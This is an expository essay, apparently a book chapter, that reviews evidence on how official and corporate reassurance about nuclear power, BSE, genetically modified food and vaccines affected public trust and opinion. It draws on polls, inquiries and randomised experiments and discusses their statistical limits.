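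Ten weeks after the commission's statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island lost cooling water and about half of its core melted. WASH-1400 had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so on that estimate there was about a 2 per cent chance that a core would already have melted. One accident can't show how wrong the estimate was, but it made the estimate look optimistic. The study's method did better, because it had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important routes to a meltdown, and the accident involved both.

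In July 1977, 69 per cent of Americans polled by CBS News and the *New York Times* approved of building more nuclear plants. In April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, 46 per cent did. Some of this 23-point drop probably came before the accident, since Gamson and Modigliani noted that support was already declining by then. They also noted that it recovered somewhat once the burst of publicity ended. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had also opened 12 days before the accident.

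Utilities lost enthusiasm for nuclear power before the public did. According to a pro-nuclear account from the Hoover Institution, orders for new plants peaked at close to fifty a year in 1973–74 and then fell suddenly. Slower growth in electricity demand and rising construction costs were major causes. Because the fall began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the accident can't be the main reason American companies stopped ordering reactors.

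The government retracted its reassurance too close to the accident for the polls to separate the two effects on approval cleanly, though most people had probably never heard of WASH-1400. Later accidents suggest that the meltdown itself caused most of the drop, because support fell after them without any retraction of an American safety study. Approval in the same poll series was down to 34 per cent after Chernobyl in 1986. It had risen to 57 per cent by 2008, and was 43 per cent just after the Fukushima accident in March 2011.

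### Selling Yucca Mountain to Nevada

The best-measured reassurance campaign followed a decision about nuclear waste rather than an accident. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, the only candidate site for the country's most radioactive waste. *The 1991 Nevada State Telephone Survey* (Flynn, Mertz and Slovic, 1991), conducted that spring, found that 80 per cent of respondents would vote against the repository and 64 per cent did not trust the US Department of Energy to disclose serious problems with it.

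The American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, responded with a three-year advertising plan costing $8.7 million, or about $7 per Nevada resident. *Nevada Bets Against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995) describes the advertisements, which a popular former sportscaster narrated. In one, a train rammed a truck carrying a waste cask, to show that the cask would survive. In another, government scientists explained that nuclear waste would not explode. Others told viewers that living near a nuclear plant would not give them cancer.

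The polling firm Decision Research, where Flynn and Slovic worked, questioned more than 500 Nevadans between 25 October and 7 November, a few weeks into the campaign. About 72 per cent had seen the advertisements. Of those, fewer than 15 per cent said the advertisements had made them more supportive of the repository, 32 per cent said less supportive, and nearly half did not believe the advertisements. The Reno Gazette-Journal's *Friends, foes claiming support in polls on Yucca Mountain project* (1991) shows that opponents of the repository announced the results, although Stauber and Rampton attribute the poll to the industry. Decision Research had also done the spring survey for a state agency, and Nevada was fighting the project.

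Then a utility executive leaked the plans for the campaign, which the industry had publicly described as education. *Nuclear Industry Discovers Solution to Waste Problem* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1991) quoted the plans' military language, including a "political beachhead" in Nevada and advertising as "air cover" for friendly politicians. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys began parodying the sportscaster as "Ron Ditto", and a restaurant advertised its tomatoes by putting one through the tests for waste casks.

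The results looked worse by the following summer. In *Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions*, Mushkatel and Pijawka (1992) surveyed 701 people in the Las Vegas area, and 65 per cent had seen or heard the advertisements. Only 3.3 per cent said the advertisements had increased their trust in the government's plans, while almost 41 per cent reported less trust and about 60 per cent reported no change. (The published figures add up to more than 100 per cent.) A later survey, reported in the anti-nuclear newsletter WISE News Communique (1994), found that 10 per cent were more supportive and almost 30 per cent were less supportive.

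In *The Nevada Initiative*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) called the campaign a fiasco. They concluded that its managers had misunderstood the controversy, had been caught attempting covert manipulation and, most importantly, lacked the trust they needed to be believed. The first poll ended before the leak became news, so the leak can't explain the hostile reactions in that poll, though it may explain some of the lost trust in 1992.

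### Did the advertisements backfire?

Asking people how an advertisement affected them is a poor way to measure its effect. A viewer who already hated the repository may answer "less supportive" to show that she disliked the advertisement, even though she would have voted no anyway. People also remember their earlier opinions badly, and the surveys had no control group.

Polls on the repository itself are more useful, and they don't show opposition growing.

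| Survey | People asked | Against the repository |
|---|---|---|
| 1989, in Flynn and colleagues | Nevadans | 69% |
| March–April 1991, before the advertisements, in Flynn and colleagues | Nevadans | 80% |
| October–November 1991, in Reno Gazette-Journal | Nevadans | 74% |
| June–July 1992, in Mushkatel and Pijawka | Las Vegas area | 74% |
| Published May 1994, in WISE News Communique | Nevadans | 69% |

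Opposition was 6 points lower a few weeks into the campaign than it had been in the spring. The margin of error for the difference is about 5 points, with about 500 people in each survey, so the drop was probably not just chance. The advertisements may have won over a few people, but the spring figure may equally have been unusually high, since opposition in 1989 was no greater than in 1994.

These figures are compatible with the hostile reactions. If three-quarters of viewers already opposed the repository and the advertisements made many of them angrier, the number of opponents would not change. The campaign failed to persuade the state and probably lost the industry some goodwill, but the evidence doesn't show that it turned Nevadans against the repository, since most of them already opposed it.

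The industry could still promote nuclear power by advertising its benefits. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) reported that a national campaign in 1989 had tested five times better than the norm for corporate advertising. The commercial it reproduced was about ending dependence on foreign oil and didn't discuss safety. The measure came from the campaign's own side, and people who like a commercial may still oppose a waste dump. Even so, a benefit may be easier to advertise than safety.

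Mushkatel and Pijawka also asked people what might change their minds. About 46 per cent thought they would probably revise their view if a neutral source told them that the risks were lower than they believed, compared with only 33 per cent if the Department of Energy told them. Public access to the department's scientific information and decisions would improve trust at least somewhat for 64 per cent, and 63 per cent said the same of giving the public or the state more control. People were predicting their own reactions, but their answers agree with Slovic's finding that outside control builds trust.

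On 29 June, after 273 of the survey interviews were done, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck about 12 miles from Yucca Mountain. The share of people giving the repository the highest possible risk rating was 33 per cent before the earthquake and 38.5 per cent after, a difference small enough to be chance. When interviewers mentioned the earthquake in the question, the share was 51 per cent, so the reminder made a bigger difference than the earthquake alone.

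None of this shows whether the repository was safe. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman quote the physicist Harold Lewis, who considered the disposal of such waste a "non-risk", technically easy but politically impossible. Lewis was clearly willing to criticize the industry, since his review had embarrassed the commission in 1979, but Nevadans remained unconvinced.

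### Japan's safety myth

Japan's government and nuclear industry promoted what the Japanese call the *safety myth*, the belief that a severe nuclear accident could not happen there, and appear to have been influenced by it themselves. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami cut off almost all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent parliamentary commission led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported in July 2012 that the accident was "profoundly manmade" and preventable.

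Kurokawa's commission identified several missed chances. In the early 1990s regulators told power companies that they did not have to consider a long loss of all electricity, because it was so unlikely, and then asked the companies to help write the justification. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for losing large parts of their equipment. Japan's regulator knew about these measures but did not pass them on to Tepco, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. In 2006, when another government body proposed bringing emergency planning around plants closer to international standards, the regulator resisted, partly because the change might make residents anxious.

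Once officials have told a town that a severe accident can't happen, a realistic evacuation drill looks like an admission that it can. Improving an existing plant raises a similar problem, because residents may ask whether it was unsafe before, and opponents may raise the question in court. A regulator can avoid these questions by not pursuing realistic drills or plant improvements.

The safety myth wasn't the only cause. The commission put much of the blame on collusion between regulators and the companies they were supposed to supervise, and a regulator that depends on an industry may neglect safety whatever it tells the public. Nobody can test how Japan's nuclear programme would have gone without the reassurance, but the commission had documents and testimony about why officials acted as they did, which are better evidence for this kind of effect than a poll would be.

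Poor preparation also contributed to deaths. Radiation killed few if any people at Fukushima, but the authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, many of them deaths of elderly people moved from hospitals and care homes. Some of those people might have lived if officials had planned for such an accident, which they expected never to happen.

### A low death rate

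Even with these deaths included, nuclear power has killed few people for the energy it produces. Our World in Data estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. The nuclear figure depends on how many cancer deaths are attributed to Chernobyl. It would rise to about 0.1 if Chernobyl eventually killed 9,000 people, a projection the World Health Organization published in 2006.

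The campaigners were broadly right that nuclear power is safer than the main alternative of their day. They were wrong to attach numbers like 1 in 5 billion to it, and the Japanese authorities were disastrously wrong to treat a rare accident as an impossible one. A low average death rate does not justify either claim, because it describes what has happened so far and is little guide to how well a particular plant will cope with a tsunami. Later estimates of accident risk are also calculations, not measurements. *State of the art analysis of the potential consequences*, a pro-nuclear blog post from Atomic Insights, quotes a later commission study whose modelled cancer risks were thousands of times below the official safety goal.

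### Why support recovered

Americans have become much more supportive of nuclear power in the last decade. In a March 2025 Gallup poll, 61 per cent favoured using it, up from a low of 44 per cent in 2016 and one point below the 2010 record (*Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*). Gallup (2026) found that 46 per cent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear energy, up from 32 per cent in 2019.

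*2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti Research, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Americans favour nuclear energy, a record, up from about half in 1983. These figures deserve some caution because Bisconti also offers advice on strengthening support. But Bisconti describes most Americans as "fence-sitters" who only somewhat favour or somewhat oppose nuclear energy, and 52 per cent of respondents to Gallup's 2025 poll likewise chose one of those two answers. Because these opinions are weakly held, they could shift again after an accident.

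One explanation is the price of oil, since Gallup has generally found more support for nuclear energy when oil is expensive (The Washington Times, 2023). This fits the low in support in 2016, when oil was cheap, but not the latest rise. Support was 51 per cent in March 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed oil above $100 a barrel, and 61 per cent in March 2025, when oil cost about $70.

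Fading memories of nuclear accidents may also help. In 2026 Gallup found that adults under 35, all born after Chernobyl, were evenly divided over having a nuclear plant built in their area, with 50 per cent in favour and 47 per cent opposed, while people aged 55 and over opposed it by 59 to 39 per cent. But memory can't fully explain public support, since Gallup found that support for nuclear energy fell from 57 per cent in 2012, a year after Fukushima, to 44 per cent in 2016. Growing demand for electricity, including from technology companies, and concern about climate change have also given people new reasons to want reactors.

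Reassurance about safety may also have contributed, but no study separates it from these other influences. The polls show that support can recover without a new safety campaign on the scale of Nevada's, and that a long period without a bad domestic accident helps, or at least does no harm. People are still less willing to accept a plant near their homes. In 2026, 45 per cent of Americans favoured a nuclear plant in their own area and 53 per cent opposed one, compared with 34 per cent in favour and 63 per cent opposed in 2001. Opposition to a nearby AI data centre was higher, at seven in ten according to Gallup.

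## Official and corporate reassurance about genetically modified food

While Japanese regulators were avoiding any talk of severe accidents, British ministers were telling the public that beef was safe. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in British cattle in 1986. Nobody knew then whether people could catch it. In 1989 the government's expert advisers, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, thought this was very unlikely but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

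Ministers passed on the first half of this advice much more often than the second. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. Stephen Dorrell, a later health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef". The BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports an interview in which he admitted this was a mistake. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, has killed 178 people in Britain.

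The next government appointed a senior judge, Lord Phillips, to lead the BSE Inquiry (2000), which examined the official response up to the day of the announcement. Nick Brown, then agriculture minister, quoted its main findings in *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report* (2000). Phillips found that ministers had not lied, because they sincerely believed the risk was remote. But they were so preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which Phillips called "a mistake". After the announcement, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in government statements about risk in general. According to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, officials had repeatedly called beef safe without explaining that BSE might be able to infect people. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow'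 Illness, Report Says* adds that officials wanted to protect beef exports.

A minister who had ruled out any conceivable risk could not tell the public in 1996 that something unlikely had happened, a defence that would have been open to one who had called the risk "remote".

### The evidence on modified food

Later in 1996, shipments of genetically modified (GM) soya from America began to reach Europe. GM crops contain DNA that scientists have changed directly, for example to make a plant survive weedkiller. Companies and officials again told the public that a new food was safe, and this time the claim has held up well.

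In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* (2019) also says there is no scientific evidence of harm to health. In a 2014 Pew survey, 88 per cent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults.

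This consensus is about the health effects of approved foods. It doesn't establish that every future modification will be safe, or settle objections to weedkiller use and companies' control of seed. Much of the evidence came after the 1990s, so it was not available to Europeans who were cautious then.

### Monsanto's advertisements

In the summer of 1998 Monsanto, the American company that sold the modified soya seed, spent £1 million on advertisements in the British press. The trade publication BioWorld reported that Monsanto's own pollster, Greenberg Research, had found that the share of people who considered GM food unacceptable rose from 38 per cent in October 1997 to 51 per cent in September 1998. BioWorld published the figures after someone leaked them to Greenpeace.

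The advertisements probably did not cause most of this rise. Greenberg also asked about the term "genetic modification", and 36 per cent viewed it negatively in October 1997, 44 per cent in May 1998 and 50 per cent in September. So more than half of that increase came before the summer. In August the scientist Arpad Pusztai also said on television that modified potatoes harmed rats, which other scientists disputed. As in Nevada, the polls show that the campaign failed to win the public over, but they can't show that it backfired.

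Monsanto's advertisements may have had some success with their intended audience, which, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*, was the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society. Greenberg found growing support among members of parliament, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite", but without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether the advertisements caused it.

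Greenberg blamed the wider hostility partly on BSE, which had damaged confidence in scientists, regulators and the food supply, and also blamed Monsanto for leaving retailers to win over their customers. One retailer complained that shoppers had been told "Here it is, lump it." American exporters did not separate modified soya from ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid the modified kind.

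The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's watchdog, received 81 complaints about the advertisements. Its *Annual Report 1999* says that Monsanto was entitled to express its opinions but that some of its claims were misleading. Monsanto (1999) apologised in August and listed the four complaints the watchdog had upheld. Two were about advertisements implying that over 20 countries, including Britain, had approved its modified potatoes and tomatoes. The third was about Monsanto's claim of 20 years of safety testing, of which it could document only 16. The fourth was about an advertisement that quoted academics without making clear that experts disagreed about whether genetic modification was merely an extension of traditional plant breeding.

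None of these rulings found the food unsafe, and the watchdog rejected most of the complaints, including some about environmental benefits. But Monsanto had exaggerated how long and how widely others had tested and approved its products, which gave its opponents a real error to publicise. The ruling can't explain the fall in support that Greenberg measured, which came almost a year earlier.

In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference, "We have irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded." *Genetically Modified Food Debate* (Maclean's, 1999) reports that he thought people had seen the company's confidence as arrogance.

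### Asking the public instead

The British government tried a different approach in the summer of 2003, sponsoring a national debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The debate included public meetings and a questionnaire that anyone could complete. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes the debate's aim of learning about the public's views, "particularly at the grass roots level".

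More than 36,000 people returned the questionnaire, but a large response can still be unrepresentative. In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) investigated *self-selection*, the tendency of people with strong views to take part more often than others. Suppose that 36 per cent of the public oppose GM food and that opponents are ten times as likely as everyone else to fill in a form. Opponents will then return 360 forms for every 64 from other people, or 85 per cent of the total, however many forms are collected this way.

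*British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (FoodNavigator, 2004) attributes the figure of 36 per cent to a survey that the debate's independent evaluators commissioned to check its results. The polling company MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people at home just after the debate ended. The other 64 per cent did not necessarily support GM food, since some may have been undecided. According to the Open University, the organisers had also planned to compare the views of people who came to meetings with those of ten discussion groups, recruited mostly from people not active on the issue.

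In the same MORI survey, published as Ipsos' *GM Food*, 79 per cent agreed that organisations separate from government were needed to regulate GM food. Survey respondents readily agree with statements like this, but Nevadans also trusted outside control more than the responsible department.

### Information that changed choices but not minds

Monsanto's polls could not separate the effect of a message from the effect of everything else in the news. *The biotechnology communication paradox* (Scholderer and Frewer, 2003) separated the two in an experiment with 1,650 people in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain. *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* (Scholderer, 2004) describes how the experiment worked.

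In the summer of 1999, interviewers stopped shoppers in large malls. They excluded anyone who gave gene technology in food the lowest possible rating on three questions, so the firmest opponents did not take part. Each participant saw four beers or four yoghurts and ranked them by preference. One of the four was labelled as genetically modified and had some advantage. The GM beer took less energy to make, for instance, and the GM yoghurt was fat-free and smooth without additives.

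Some participants first received one of four kinds of information:

- a glossy brochure with the arguments of both supporters and opponents, and what each side stood to gain
- a sheet explaining how genetic modification had improved the particular beer or yoghurt
- an advertisement appealing to people who like new things
- an advertisement appealing to social values

A control group saw the labelled products and nothing else. The researchers tested the advertisements only in Denmark and Germany.

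| Information received | Chose the GM product |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3% |
| Social values advertisement | 15.0% |
| Balanced brochure | 14.0% |
| Product sheet | 14.0% |
| Advertisement for people who like new things | 13.3% |

None of the materials changed people's attitudes to GM food, but all of them made people less likely to choose it. The balanced brochure reduced that likelihood about as much as the advertisements did. The size of the effect is uncertain because the control group had only about 200 people. A rough calculation puts the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average fall at half a point to 12 points.

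Scholderer and Frewer argue that the information activated attitudes people already held. A woman who vaguely dislikes genetic engineering might pick the GM beer because it is cheap, without giving the label much thought. If she has just read four pages about genetic engineering, her dislike is fresh in her mind and she picks another beer, even though her opinion hasn't changed.

Scholderer later found no direct signs of activation in the data from 1,405 of the participants. If reading had activated people's attitudes, their ratings of GM food before and after should have matched more closely than the control group's, but they did not. He suggests that the ratings may already have been too consistent to become more so, or that the opening questions had activated everyone's attitudes, including the control group's. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the choices, because a control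 group with activated attitudes should have avoided the GM product as often as everyone else. The fall in choices is therefore better established than its cause, which may simply have been that people wondered why a yoghurt needed a leaflet.

The researchers also varied whether the brochure and the product sheet were attributed to an industry association, a consumer association or the European Commission. People's earlier opinion of the technology explained about 7 per cent of the variation in how expert they thought the source was, while the source's identity explained about 4 per cent. A companion article, *Communicating about the risks and benefits of genetically modified foods* (2003), concludes that attitudes to GM food were driving trust in the source, and that trust did little to change attitudes. Finding a more trusted spokesperson may therefore fail to reassure sceptics, who may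 start to doubt the spokesperson.

Scholderer goes further and warns that consumer groups could lose credibility by promoting GM food. The experiment can't show this, because participants didn't rate the sources before reading the texts attributed to them.

In an earlier working paper on the experiment, Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues (2000) caution that the results probably apply only where people have established attitudes to GM food. Someone hearing about a technology for the first time has no existing attitude to activate.

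### Other attempts to persuade

Most of these materials described the benefits of GM food, so they were closer to favourable messages than to reassurance. Miles and Frewer (2002), whose work Scholderer reviews, came closer to testing reassurance about control. They gave some of their 1,150 participants in Italy, Norway and Britain a page explaining how new detection methods and rules would let authorities trace GM ingredients through the food chain. The page had no effect on perceived risk, benefit, control or trust. People may not have cared whether officials could trace an ingredient if they could not avoid it.

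Scholderer also reviews a German experiment from 1998 in which about 400 people said what they were thinking as they read articles and watched television reports on gene technology. The more favourable the report, the more objections people thought of, and on average their attitudes didn't change.

In *Tailored communication changes consumers’ attitudes and product preferences for genetically modified food*, a later Swedish team, Sleboda and Lagerkvist, had more success with the *mental models* approach, in which researchers first find out what laypeople believe about a risk and then write messages that address those beliefs. Their messages changed both attitudes and product preferences. A general brochure may fail because it covers questions that readers don't have.

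### Labels in Vermont

On 1 July 2016 Vermont became the only American state to make companies label GM food. The label had to include "produced with genetic engineering" or similar words, with no judgement on whether that was good or bad. Many scientific organisations opposed such laws, partly because they feared that shoppers would take a compulsory label as a warning.

In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) combined surveys of 7,871 people and compared answers in Vermont with those from the rest of the country. The surveys measured opposition and concern on separate scales from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more opposition or concern.

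| Survey | Vermont: opposition | Rest of the US: concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels required from July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Their method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Vermont, so that national news affecting everyone cancels out. Average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 after. Average concern elsewhere rose from 3.23 to 3.27. The estimated effect of the labels is therefore

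$$(3.62 - 3.85) - (3.27 - 3.23) \approx -0.28$$

allowing for rounding, or 7 per cent of the scale's range.

Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19 per cent reduction in opposition, comes from a version of the analysis that allows for separate trends in Vermont and the rest of the country. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, so the estimate in this version is based on the assumption that it would have kept rising without them, which increases the estimated effect to 0.59 points. Dividing 0.59 by Vermont's predicted score after labelling, 3.08, gives 19 per cent. The percentage is a reduction in the opposition score, not the share of opponents who changed sides.

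The result also depends heavily on which surveys are compared. Opposition in Vermont and concern elsewhere were each almost the same in March 2017 as three years earlier. Most of the estimated fall comes from the high reading in March 2016 and the low one in November. Perhaps the argument over labelling temporarily raised opposition, which subsided once the law took effect.

The two sets of surveys also asked different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported GM ingredients in the food supply, while other Americans said online how worried they were that GM food was a health hazard in what they would eat over the next two weeks. The method removes any constant difference between answers to the two questions, but a political fight could change opposition to a technology without changing how much people worry about their own food. Also, because only Vermont required labels,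 anything else that changed opinion there that year would look like an effect of the labels.

These problems leave it unclear whether the labels reduced opposition for long. The evidence against the scientists' fear is stronger, because opposition was no higher eight months after labelling began than in 2014.

### Control, familiar brands and alarm

Opposition may have fallen because labels give people a sense of control. Shoppers who can see which products are modified can refuse them, so eating them becomes a voluntary risk, which people usually find less worrying. This would also help explain the anger at unlabelled soya in Britain. However, Kolodinsky and Lusk did not measure people's sense of control, and they acknowledge that their data can't show why opposition fell.

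Lusk offered another possibility in a Purdue University press release by Brian Wallheimer. Shoppers may have seen the label on brands they had bought for years and concluded that GM ingredients must be all right.

Labels can also put people off. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* (2021) cites an experiment by Lefebvre and colleagues in which a label disclosing genetic modification lowered people's intention to buy a product and the price they would pay, especially for animal products. In the paper's own study, however, labels made no significant difference to which foods students said they would choose, even among those who noticed the label and believed GM food was dangerous.

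A label could therefore make someone less likely to buy a product but also less opposed to its sale. Vermont's surveys measured only opposition, while most label experiments measure only how likely people are to buy.

Since 2022, companies throughout the United States have had to disclose GM ingredients, usually with the word "bioengineered". *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods* (Howell, Newcomb and colleagues, 2025) says the term was meant to reduce confusion. The national rule is a poor test of the Vermont result because it applies in every state, leaving none for comparison. It also lets companies use a code that shoppers must scan with a phone, which gives shoppers less control than words on the packet.

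## Reassurance and candour about vaccines

A "bioengineered" label discloses that a food is genetically modified but gives no assurance that it is safe. Health officials have a harder choice, because they want people to accept a vaccine but must also decide how much to say about its side effects. The evidence on vaccines is stronger than the evidence on nuclear power or GM food because several teams have randomised which kind of message people read.

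Reassurance about vaccines also usually rests on good safety data. In *The Migration of Trust*, for example, the physician Gounder points to large studies in several countries and decades of surveillance, none of which found a causal link between vaccines and autism. But vaccines have side effects, and a few are serious. In 2021 doctors linked the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccines to very rare but potentially fatal blood clots. An official who simply calls a vaccine safe may therefore be right on balance but omit rare, serious side effects.

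### Vague and open descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, tested whether leaving out a vaccine's drawbacks makes people more willing to accept it. Their preregistered experiments used representative samples totalling more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Some participants read vague, reassuring information that played down any drawbacks of a vaccine. Others read open descriptions of its features, which were positive, neutral or negative depending on the version. As an invented example, "the vaccine has been carefully tested and works well" is vague, while "it prevents illness in 90 people out of 100" and "one person in ten gets a fever" are open.

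Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that open information about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in health authorities. Open information about positive or neutral features increased support for vaccination. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

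So candour reduced acceptance only when there was bad news to report. An official may lose little by describing both the benefits and the mild side effects of a good vaccine. If a side effect is serious, the official has to accept lower uptake now in exchange for trust. In these experiments, vagueness reduced trust without increasing acceptance, so it did not avoid this trade-off.

Aarhus University says that vague communication lowers acceptance, whereas the paper's abstract says only that it doesn't raise acceptance. The weaker claim is reason enough to avoid vagueness.

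Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argues that vague messages make people suspect that someone is misleading them. He thinks the hesitancy that candour causes is easier to address, because it is based on reasons and officials can explain why the vaccine is still worth having. He also expects trust to help when people need another dose or face another health crisis. This last point is a forecast, because the experiments measured only trust and acceptance of the vaccine described.

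Another team tested something similar in December 2020, in a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people. First, some participants saw a range of uncertainty around the figures for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness. Seeing the range did not reduce their belief in the figures or their intention to take the vaccine. Participants then learned that the results were worse than expected but still within the range. Those who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine than those who had not.

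Candour does not always reduce acceptance. In a British experiment with 2,097 people, detailed information about COVID-19 vaccines, including clinical trial results, had no significant effect on intentions to be vaccinated or on worry about side effects. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, a randomised trial, found that putting the risk of side effects in context raised the share of people who intended to be vaccinated by 6.1 percentage points. A health authority that discloses a rare side effect can therefore recover some of the lost acceptance by helping people judge how rare it is.

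People who distrust vaccines often say they want more openness. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 per cent of this group felt key information was missing. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, as with the Nevada advertisements. When participants ranked messages by trustworthiness, they placed one that gave absolute benefits and harms no higher than one that gave only the relative benefit.

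### Strong and weak denials of risk

Petersen and colleagues compared vague messages with specific ones. In two experiments described by BPS Research Digest (2012), Cornelia Betsch and Katharina Sachse instead compared a firm denial of risk with a hedged one. In the first, 115 people imagined being the parent of an eight-month-old whose paediatrician had recommended a vaccine against a fictitious disease. They read anti-vaccine claims, supposedly from the internet, and then rebuttals.

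Half of the participants read weak rebuttals, such as "There is only sporadic evidence that repeated vaccinations overwhelm the immune system," as quoted by Scientific American. The other half read strong rebuttals, which said there was no evidence. People who read the strong rebuttals thought the vaccine was riskier and were less inclined to vaccinate. The difference was larger among people who preferred complementary medicine.

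The second experiment, with 119 people, attributed the rebuttals to either a pharmaceutical company, which people distrusted, or a government health department, which they trusted. Strong denials did worse than weak ones only when they came from the company. This fits the theory that people use trust to judge a risk they can't assess themselves. They may hear a drug company's claim that there is no risk as a sales pitch, and find the company more honest if it admits there is a little evidence of risk.

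Betsch and Sachse offer two other explanations. An absolute denial may draw more attention to the possibility of risk, or it may provoke people into thinking of stronger objections. They advise organisations that don't know how much the public trusts them to use moderate wording.

These experiments compare two kinds of reassurance, so they don't show that a strong denial is worse than saying nothing. Both kinds might have calmed people who had just read a list of frightening claims, with the weak denial calming them more. The samples were also small. With about 57 people per wording, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation, and the second had about 30 people for each combination of wording and source.

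The advice also conflicts with accuracy when the strong statement is true. If researchers have looked thoroughly for a harm and found nothing, saying there is "only sporadic evidence" of it overstates the danger.

### A correction that worked and still did harm

*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), by Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, tested vaccine messages on a nationally representative sample of 1,759 Americans with children at home. In June and July 2011, the parents first answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines. About twelve days later, each read either one of four messages about MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, or a text about the pros and cons of feeding birds.

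Three of the messages came almost word for word from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. One corrected the claim that MMR causes autism, one described the symptoms and dangers of the three diseases, and one was a mother's account of her baby's stay in hospital with measles. The fourth was a set of pictures of children with the diseases.

The table gives the estimates for the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines.

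| What parents read | Strongly agree that some vaccines cause autism | Think serious MMR side effects very likely | Very likely to give a future child MMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeding | 8.9% | 7.7% | 70% |
| Correction about autism | 5.1% | No significant change | 45% |
| Description of the diseases | No significant change | No significant change | No significant increase |
| Mother's story | No significant change | 13.8% | No significant increase |
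| Pictures of sick children | 12.6% | No significant change | No significant increase |

The correction reduced the false belief, but the same parents became much less likely to say they would vaccinate. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that these parents defended their attitude by thinking of other objections. A father who learns that MMR doesn't cause autism may start to worry about fevers instead. Scholderer and Frewer's shoppers behaved somewhat similarly. After reading about genetic engineering, they avoided the GM beer, but their opinion of the technology didn't change.

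The researchers measured the fall in intention with an *odds ratio*. A 70 per cent probability means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. The correction multiplied these odds by 0.36, giving 0.84, a probability of about 45 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.20 to 0.64. If 70 per cent is right for parents who read about birds, the figure for parents who read the correction could be from about 32 to 60 per cent. The size of the fall is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce one this large, even allowing for the number of comparisons in the study.

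These parents' average attitude to vaccination was 3.0, the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale, and most of those who had read nothing about MMR intended to vaccinate, so they were not committed opponents. Among parents with more favourable attitudes, the correction had no significant effect on intention, which was already very high.

The frightening messages also backfired, although fear appeals are slightly persuasive on average. The mother's story nearly doubled the share of parents who thought serious side effects very likely, perhaps because hearing about a baby in danger made other dangers to babies, including vaccine side effects, easier to imagine. The result for pictures is much weaker. The odds ratio was 1.47, with a confidence interval starting at 1.02, so it would not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

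The study measured what parents said they would do, not whether they vaccinated their children. Parents also weren't told that the messages came from the CDC, so the study can't show whether a trusted source would have prevented the fall in stated intent to vaccinate.

### How often corrections backfire

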